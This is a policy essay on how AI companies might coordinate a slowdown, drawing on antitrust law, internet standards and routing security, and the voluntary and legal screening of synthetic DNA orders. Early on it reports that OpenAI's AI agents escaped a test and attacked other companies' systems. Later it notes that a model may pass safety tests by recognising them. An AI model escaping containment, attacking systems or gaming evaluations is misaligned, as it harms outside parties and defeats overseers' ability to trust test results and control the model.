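In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks the proposal made little sense then. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of 2023, so they would not have known how to use the time.

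By 2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted to be able to slow down. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies' systems. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

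*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate pause. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

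Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models more reliable.

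The heads of the three main rivals agreed within a day, or nine hours according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

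Governments were much less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. The accord Trump signed with the companies later that month concerned monitoring and audits.

### The pauses developers say they have made

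OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed some of their own work without waiting for an agreement. Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | When work would resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, with tighter security and monitoring |
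| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | After smaller runs gave more evidence that the model would behave |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Once OpenAI was confident that it had more safeguards |
| Late November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | No date given |
| Late November 2026 | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | In January, six weeks late |

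OpenAI's August pauses followed its own policy, which required stronger safeguards for models beyond a certain threshold of hacking ability. The company had found that its Astra model might cross that threshold, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). In September, OpenAI researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

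Anthropic said no particular safety problem had prompted its delay. It used the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its model files better against theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

These pauses were real sacrifices. Anthropic announced its delay within days of first selling shares to the public, when investors were watching closely. But the pauses were short. Six weeks is about a third of the leading models' estimated lead over freely downloadable ones, and the companies' willingness to give up that much is weak evidence that they would give up all of it. Some rivals may not have slowed at all. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause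 with Meta's acceleration.

In each case the company also chose what to stop and judged for itself when it was safe to resume. This exposes AI to the unilateralist's curse, and the risk grows with every new model. If ten developers each made this judgement about two successive models, with a 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be 64%. Altman seemed to see separate decisions as a stopgap. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes him as saying that the field will have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

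Amodei now calls for legislation. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, along with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that this leaves out the most important case, a pause that includes every relevant country, and asks Amodei whether he would want one. Zvi also highlights Amodei's concession that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

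### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

University biologists could agree to stop an experiment without much legal risk because they were not selling competing products. AI companies do sell competing products, so a similar agreement between them could carry more risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal "per se", which means without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

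A promise to slow down together looks much like an agreement to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court's choice between the two approaches would decide the case, because a good safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement that the court sees as a plain restriction on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court said that a group cannot defend such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

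Antitrust law gives companies more freedom if each sets its own timetable. Holland & Knight says a court would treat rivals quite differently if they funded safety research together but decided separately when to develop and release their models. Sharing technical warnings is safer still. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, that statement is a useful model for reports of flaws and misuse, but probably doesn't cover talks about training budgets, release dates or the pace of development. A pause is therefore hard to design, because companies need a mutual promise to overcome free riding, and that promise is the one most likely to break the law.

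Subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI six days after Amodei's September essay. They claim that the public replies of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions worth less, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but object to competitors dealing with the danger by agreement. They will have to prove there was an agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately.

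Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Officials have mostly resisted an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because it is already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any company with a concern. He said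 that none had asked, and that the department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow one in a draft of the annual defence bill.

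The companies also lack general guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, as AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance could help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement and say whether it would sue. But a favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, so companies that want firm protection for a joint slowdown would need Congress to authorise or require it.

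## Writing standards that others adopt: internet engineers and routing security

Antitrust law gives competitors more room to agree on a technical standard than on a joint slowdown. Internet engineers have written such standards for more than half a century without the power to make anyone use them. The standards that let computers exchange data are now used on almost every network, but those that stop one network from harming another have spread much more slowly.

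### How the IETF makes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal members. Anyone may join its mailing lists or attend its meetings, and people take part as individuals, even if a company pays for their time. A proposal begins as a draft on a public website. A working group debates the text, mostly by email, and sends the result to a steering group of senior engineers. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the steering group gives the public at least two weeks to object, then decides whether to publish the draft as a "proposed standard". For a standard to advance further under the 1996 rules, at least two teams had to build it independently and show that their products worked together. A draft revision of the same title (Salz and Bradner, 2026) has two levels of standard instead of three, but still reserves the top level for designs that have worked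 in practice.

IETF working groups are supposed to decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group reaches rough consensus when it has properly considered every technical objection, even if some objectors remain unhappy. A good chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a design, and why. To gauge the feeling in a room, the chair may ask each side to hum. Resnick argues that a hundred people with no technical argument should not defeat five who have one. He wrote partly to complain that IETF decisions increasingly looked just like votes.

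*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) states that the organisation does not police the use of the standards it publishes.

### Why TCP/IP spread

People follow most IETF standards because they want to reach other people who follow them. TCP/IP, the internet's basic pair of protocols, divides data into packets, addresses them and resends any that go missing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that installing it costs a network $50 and that each other network it can then reach is worth $1 to it. A newcomer loses $30 by joining if 20 others use TCP/IP, but gains $950 if 1,000 do. Once more than 50 others use it, joining is worthwhile, and the standard needs no inspectors because a network that implements it incorrectly mostly cuts itself off.

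In the example, somebody has to support the first 50 users. For the internet, the US government did much of this. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, whose engineers began the Requests for Comments in 1969. ARPA also funded the development of TCP/IP, and the Defense Department made the ARPANET's users switch to it at the start of 1983. The National Science Foundation later required TCP/IP on a network for universities. Federal agencies helped pay for the IETF's administration into the 1990s, and the government supervised the internet's central registry of names and numbers until 2016.

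But government support did not guarantee success. In the late 1980s many governments backed a rival set of protocols called OSI, and from 1990 the United States told its agencies to buy products that used it. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, blame OSI's failure on a committee that designed an elaborate system in advance, whereas the IETF's engineers standardised protocols that already worked.

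### How one network can take another's addresses

The internet has no central map, so each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. They do this using the Border Gateway Protocol, which has no built-in check that a network has any right to the addresses it announces. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block, because it is normally more precise.

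On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom was trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan. It announced 256 addresses as its own, from a block of 1,024 that YouTube had announced. RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry, shows in *YouTube Hijacking* that PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, passed the announcement on. Routers around the world then sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. Refice's *YouTube (Prefix) Hijacking* puts the outage at two hours and 16 minutes.

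CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* called the underlying problem "transitive trust": PCCW trusted its customer, and other networks trusted PCCW. PCCW could have prevented the outage by accepting only announcements for addresses its customer held. But PCCW would have had to pay for those checks, while the harm from skipping them fell on YouTube and its users. Network operators also had no good way to punish anyone. In *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), a NANOG mailing list discussion from the day of the outage, one operator suspected carelessness rather than malice, and another suggested that everyone block Pakistan.

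### Filters, signatures and a pledge

The oldest of the main remedies deals with a different kind of false address, the sender's address on a packet, which an attacker can forge. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to many servers in the victim's name, and the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. BCP 38, which the IETF published in 2000, advises networks to drop packets from customers who use addresses they do not hold. Suppose this filter also costs 50 and saves each of 1,000 other networks 0.1, or 100 in total. The network that pays for the filter gains nothing from it, however many others install their own.

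A network can also protect itself by filtering arriving packets whose source addresses are forged to look internal. If incentives matter, this inbound filtering should be more common than outbound filtering. *The Closed Resolver Project* (2020) found that it was, but cautioned that it had fewer measurements of outbound filtering. Self-interest did not make inbound filtering universal, though. *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues, 2020) found 32,673 networks without it, at a time when the internet had roughly 70,000 networks.

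A newer system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), deals with false announcements like Pakistan Telecom's. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a digitally signed record that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks compare announcements with these records and reject any that conflict. The records have no effect unless other networks check them. They also cannot stop an attacker who names the rightful network as the origin and falsely claims to be on the route to it. A second kind of record is meant to catch this, but Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that only 2.5% of networks had published one by July 2026.

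In 2014 a group of network operators started a pledge called Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). Members' promises include blocking false announcements from their customers. The evidence on whether they keep their promises is mixed. *The Closed Resolver Project* found that 81 of 515 member networks still let forged packets out. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found 235 member networks that reported complete protection against forged addresses in 2023 but still carried packets with addresses that should never appear on the public internet. The reports may still have been honest, because a network can filter its own customers' packets and carry bad ones from elsewhere. But the finding shows the weakness of relying on members' own reports.

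*Source Address Validation* (2023) reports that outbound filtering was more common than inbound among MANRS members, which a simple theory of incentives would not predict, since outbound filtering mainly protects other networks. The paper suggests that reflection attacks had drawn attention to the problem. Operators who volunteer for such a pledge may also care more than most about the effect they have on other networks.

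### Why most routes now have a signature

RPKI has spread surprisingly far for a rule that only helps others. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that the share of address space with signed records had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3 since 2019. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) announced that, for the first time, most routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, had records. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, and Ipregistry give later figures. They use slightly different data, so small differences between them mean little.

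| Date | IPv4 routes with a signed record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Just over 50% | NANOG |
| February 2025 | About 54% | APNIC |
| February 2026 | 60.3% | APNIC |
| July 2026 | 65.6% | Ipregistry |

Large networks did much to make signing worthwhile. AT&T began rejecting false routes from its peers in 2019, and other big carriers followed. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that routes that conflict with a signed record now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Each large network that checks the records makes signing more valuable to address owners, much as each new user made TCP/IP more valuable. Some providers also require their customers to sign. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), a presentation from the North American registry, lists these requirements among the reasons signing has grown, along with training and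 outreach.

Signing is also fairly easy, because the registries run the system for most participants. Gouda and colleagues estimated that owners could sign nearly half of the remaining IPv4 blocks with little technical effort. But mistakes can cut networks off. Kentik describes how North Korea disconnected its own tiny internet by setting up a record wrongly.

The role of government pressure is harder to judge. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that the nine largest broadband providers report on their routing security, and the White House published a plan to improve it. Both came after coverage had passed 50%, so neither can explain how it reached that level, though they may have helped later. Gorman shows that the share of government bodies in the region that had signed up for RPKI rose from 7.6% to 20% in the year to early 2026. But the share of companies and other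 private holders that had signed up also rose, from 14.4% to 21.4%, and government bodies had signed records for only 6.9% of their address blocks.

China provides the clearest example of central action. Between April and July 2026, its national registry raised the share of Chinese routes with signed records from 4% to 81%, mostly by publishing records for the big telecom companies. Kentik mentions no government order, but the registry is a state body and the largest of those companies are state-owned. A few organisations could therefore make a change in under four months that thousands of separate owners elsewhere had taken years to make.

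Kentik credits RPKI with helping to reduce major disruptions. It also says that no major leak has involved a Chinese telecom company since China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020. That was well before China signed its routes, so something other than signatures must explain most of that improvement. Ordinary filtering is a likely explanation, but nobody has shown that the MANRS pledge caused it.

### Which AI standards would pay the adopter

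Voluntary standards spread most easily when adopters benefit from them, and large customers or partners can sometimes make adoption worthwhile. AI already has a standard that, like TCP/IP, benefits those who adopt it. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google had both announced support for it by April 2025, because their customers wanted models that worked with the same tools. The table sorts some possible AI standards by who would gain most from them.

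| AI standard | Who gains most | Closest internet case |
|---|---|---|
| A common way to connect models to software | Developers and their customers | TCP/IP |
| Protection of model files against theft | The developer | Inbound filtering |
| A common format for reporting flaws | Developers and business customers, once many use it | Signed route records |
| Checks that a model will not attack other companies' systems | Those other companies | Outbound filtering |
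| Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon | The public | Outbound filtering |

Even where adopting a standard is profitable, a developer may do too little, because it has no financial reason to consider what the public would lose if thieves stole a dangerous model. Developers have even less incentive to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. Few customers would choose a chatbot because it had passed such a test, and some biologists would be annoyed by a model that refused legitimate questions. A bank or hospital can insist on the safeguards it needs, but it has little reason to pay for those that protect strangers.

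### The case for private AI standards

Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless think private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They claim only that such standards work better than government regulation does in practice, not that they are ideal. Competing standards let an industry try several approaches and keep the best, whereas a law can lock in a bad one. Like Ogus, they think practitioners know more than officials and can revise rules more easily. Companies can offer new AI graduates salaries that no agency can match, and European officials had spent more than a year drafting the AI Act around single-purpose systems but had to rewrite it after ChatGPT came out. Private standards can also apply across borders without a treaty.

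They acknowledge that a standard, such as a rule against biased algorithms, can cost a company money without bringing any immediate benefit. But they argue that companies would still have reasons to comply. Government might regulate if companies did not, courts might treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and the public might turn against a company that chose a weaker standard.

These incentives are real, but two of the three come from the law, so the scheme is less private than it sounds. The threat of regulation is also unreliable. Mueller and Yoo cite an economic study that found evidence that it works, but chemical companies faced the same threat and their voluntary programme did not measurably cut pollution. Lawsuits deter ordinary injuries better than catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

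The internet's success is also weaker evidence for Mueller and Yoo's argument than it looks, because interoperability is an easier problem than safety. Two engineers can connect their machines and see at once whether a protocol works. An AI developer can run a safety test, but a good result may mean only that the model recognised the test or that the test missed the danger. They warn that standards written too early can create a false sense of safety. The IETF avoids this by waiting for working products, which is sensible for a protocol, but with AI it could mean waiting for an accident.

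The engineers also shared a goal, since they all wanted the data to arrive. AI companies and the public may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and technical skill cannot settle that disagreement. Some existing standards bodies are poorly placed to settle it fairly. Mueller and Yoo criticise the International Organization for Standardization, which has been working on AI since 2017, because independent experts and civil society groups cannot take part directly. Its main standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs, while the IETF's standards are free.

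Mueller and Yoo also concede that AI depends less on global uniformity than the internet does. They are mainly discussing trade between countries, but this difference also removes the best reason to comply with a standard. A network that ignores TCP/IP loses its connection to everyone else, whereas an AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still train and sell a model that puts everyone else at risk.

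## Bringing in firms that stay outside: screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can also ignore its industry's safety standard and keep selling. The largest companies have screened their orders under a shared code since 2009. But a buyer with bad intentions can use a company that never signed the code, and many signatories now want Congress to require screening.

Customers order synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's chemical units. The supplier builds the molecule and mails it to them. Laboratories use these molecules to develop vaccines, cancer treatments and diagnostic tests. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price was more than $10 a letter in 2002 and has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

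The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are freely available on the internet. As DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) explained in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, somebody could therefore make certain pathogens from synthetic DNA without having a sample. Researchers in New York State did this with poliovirus in 2002. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy a sequence that would be alarming if a stranger ordered it.

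Experts disagree about how much these checks matter. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes one view that screening is largely for show, because universities and funders already supervise this kind of research. Some sceptics add that buyers would still need practical skill to turn the DNA into a working virus. Other experts fear that AI is making that skill easier to acquire.

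### A quarrel over cost

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*, using an invented company name, had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped choose a piece that was as harmless as possible, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and lobby for regulation they considered sensible. By October 2007 they had worked out a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI. But the consortium depended on volunteers, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* records that it "gradually became inactive".

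Five German firms had meanwhile founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) and begun drafting a code of conduct. Under it, software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of known DNA sequences, and a human expert would examine the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA. Many suppliers already worked this way, but the experts' time was expensive.

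In July 2009 two of the world's largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper screening method. Software alone would check orders against a prepared list of dangerous sequences. Critics said this was less effective than what many companies were already doing, and *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The sponsors withdrew the proposal by September.

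The IASB finished its code on 3 November, but few companies were ready to sign it, as Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. Sixteen days later GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other large suppliers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol was very similar to the IASB code and committed members to using human experts, whom GeneArt and DNA2.0 had tried to remove from screening in July.

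Stephen Maurer, whose work on self-governance Loke relied on, gives much of the credit to the pharmaceutical companies. They bought a lot of DNA and had more to fear from regulators and the public than their suppliers did, so they pressed the suppliers to screen both orders and customers. A supplier that saved money on experts could lose far more if a large drug company took its business elsewhere, a penalty that the suppliers' own associations could not impose.

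Maurer had inside knowledge of the episode, but his involvement is also a reason for some caution about his account. According to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009), the Germans drew up their code with the public policy school at Berkeley where Maurer worked, and Maurer later wrote about it with Markus Fischer of Entelechon, one of the five German firms. Pharmaceutical companies sent representatives to the meeting that adopted the code, which fits Maurer's explanation but does not prove it. Many suppliers also had a reason to favor the strict method, because they were already paying for it and a weaker standard would have helped their rivals undercut them.

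### What the consortium's members promise

The IGSC protocol has five parts: screening sequences, screening customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and obeying the relevant laws. Software compares each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database. It also translates the DNA into the protein it encodes and checks that too. A human expert reviews any match and accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for more checks on the customer.

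Customers must give their institution, address and other contact details, and the supplier checks their names against government lists. Anyone who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen must also explain what it is for. Since 2017 members have promised to sell such DNA only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. They keep their screening records for eight years.

The IGSC's five founders claimed about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes in their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Nine years later, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) still used much the same figure, estimating that screening missed about 20% of the market.

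### Why 80% of the market is not 80% protection

Suppose five large companies have 80% of sales and screen perfectly, while 20 small ones share the rest and do not screen. An order chosen at random has an 80% chance of being screened. But a determined buyer who knows which companies do not screen can order from one of them, so screening by the rest of the market provides no protection against that buyer.

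A buyer who does not know which companies screen can keep trying. If each attempt has an 80% chance of reaching a company that screens, the buyer has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding one that doesn't within five attempts, and an 89% chance within ten. If the 80% rose to 95%, the chance within ten attempts would still be 40%.

Reporting refused orders to the police lowers the buyer's chance of success. Suppose that half of all refusals lead to the buyer's arrest. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of success, a 40% chance of ending in arrest and a 40% chance of leaving the buyer free to try again. The buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. If every refusal led to an arrest, it would be one in five. An 80% market share therefore gives 80% protection only if the buyer cannot tell which firms screen and the first refusal always stops the buyer from trying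 again.

Coverage also looks much lower if one counts companies instead of sales. In the example, the companies that screen have 80% of the sales but make up only 20% of the suppliers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) use this more demanding measure in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want enough secrecy to stop a criminal from working out which suppliers might let an order through, which would make it hard to tell honest laboratories which suppliers comply.

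### Two tests of the screening

Members screen perfectly in the example, but not in practice. In October 2023 researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers by ordering genetic material from which somebody could rebuild the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 were willing to supply it, including 12 members of the consortium. Kevin Esvelt, who led the work, wrote in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that obtaining the material had been "surprisingly easy".

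The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with well-known MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened the orders and customers correctly. This reply has some merit, since a supplier should trust MIT more than a stranger. But under the consortium's own protocol, a member that recognised the DNA of a regulated pathogen should have asked what it was for. Records showing that members had asked would settle much of the argument. Esvelt, like the IGSC, had an interest in the outcome, because he had helped found SecureDNA, which offers its own screening software for free.

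Researchers from Microsoft, two large DNA suppliers and several other organisations ran the second test together. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous sequences that some screening software missed. They also helped to write an update, and in a second trial the updated software caught all but 3% of these sequences. The update protects only suppliers that install it. Still, the suppliers' involvement probably made the problem easier to fix, whereas the MIT test led to a public dispute over whether there was a problem at all.

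Suppliers also differ in how sensitive their screening is and how they check that it works, according to interviews with 18 companies published in 2024 as *Screening State of Play* and cited by Epstein and colleagues. The interviewers blamed the lack of standardised oversight. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to DNA bought from a supplier, but this is little reassurance without knowing how many people have tried. That number, which is needed to apply the rule of three, could be close to zero.

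### From advice to a condition of funding

The US government published its first guidance, which was voluntary, in October 2010. Loke notes that it was weaker than either private code. Officials declined to extend screening to sequences from unregulated organisms, because scientists could not yet reliably tell from a sequence whether it was dangerous. Later measures have been broader.

| Measure | Who has to act | Status |
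|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Suppliers, voluntarily | Revised and widened in 2023 |
| US framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal money, when they buy DNA | Due to start in April 2025; President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | In use |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Suppliers | Still under consideration in June 2026 |
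| US Senate bill S. 3741, January 2026 | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it in the United States | Not yet passed; the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197 |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal money, when they buy DNA | In full force from October 2027 |

The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a replacement within months. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the White House issued it 15 months late. In the meantime, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied.

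The new policy is much stricter. Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers, who have to use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test the software and the suppliers. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory, will have to block any job that verified software has not approved. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for funding for up to five years.

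A terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy will stop dangerous buyers only if suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers also screen everyone else's. Many probably will, since federally funded customers make up a very large share of the American market. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to screen orders. The government is using the same method as the drug companies in 2009, and it has the same limit, because large buyers can influence only the suppliers that want their business.

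*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes three American experts who welcomed it with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Esvelt hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy has no force abroad and does not cover the many synthesisers already in use.

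### Why DNA makers want a law

Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that synthetic DNA providers, unlike most companies, ask the government to regulate them. In June 2026 he and the leaders of other American suppliers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. NTI reports that major suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole American market.

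Their reasoning closely follows the free-rider calculation. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the sale. A law would protect careful companies from being undercut and from some of the damage a careless one could do to them. Clear legal standards might also help a company defend itself in court if something went wrong.

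Screening has put careful companies at a growing disadvantage as DNA has become cheaper. Suppose an expert's review of an order costs $50. At the 2002 price, a gene of 2,000 letters cost $20,000, so the review would have added 0.25%. At one cent a letter, the same gene costs $20, and the review adds 250%. Only a small share of orders need a review, but suppliers told the government in 2020 that screening was taking up a markedly larger share of their costs.

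Established companies might also welcome a law that small competitors could not afford to obey. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, finds this worry largely unpersuasive because the market is competitive and cheap screening tools exist. At least two good programs are free, which answers the objection about software costs, but staff costs would still weigh more on small companies because they have fewer orders over which to spread an expert's salary. A shared, publicly funded team of reviewers would reduce this problem.

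Gammack wants audits and penalties as well, and describes a regulation without them as "a voluntary guideline wearing a government-issued name tag". This is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have little reason to ask for audits. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that the Senate bill includes both audits and adversarial testing. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

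### AI developers outside the agreements

Market share is just as misleading a measure of coverage for AI. The companies that signed the White House accord may well have most of the world's paying users, but someone who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model without effective safeguards. A better measure is how far the best model without effective safeguards lags behind the best model with them. If open-weight models are about four months behind, the leading companies' safeguards give everyone else about four months to prepare for each new danger. That time is useful if officials and companies spend it fixing software or improving defences.

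Open-weight models are harder to control than synthetic DNA in one respect. A DNA supplier decides on each order separately and can report a suspicious customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model decides only once and cannot stop people from removing the safeguards after publication. In the worked example, the risk of arrest after a refusal cut the buyer's chance of success to one in three. But someone refused by a company's chatbot can switch to a downloaded model without anyone finding out. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to apply before publication, when the developer can still test the model and withhold it.

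Large customers could have some influence over developers that stay outside, including Chinese ones. Hopkins suggests that foreign DNA suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. A Chinese AI company might likewise accept outside testing if Western banks or hospitals required it of their suppliers. Cloud companies could also refuse to host untested models. Both measures would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away to people who run it on their own computers.

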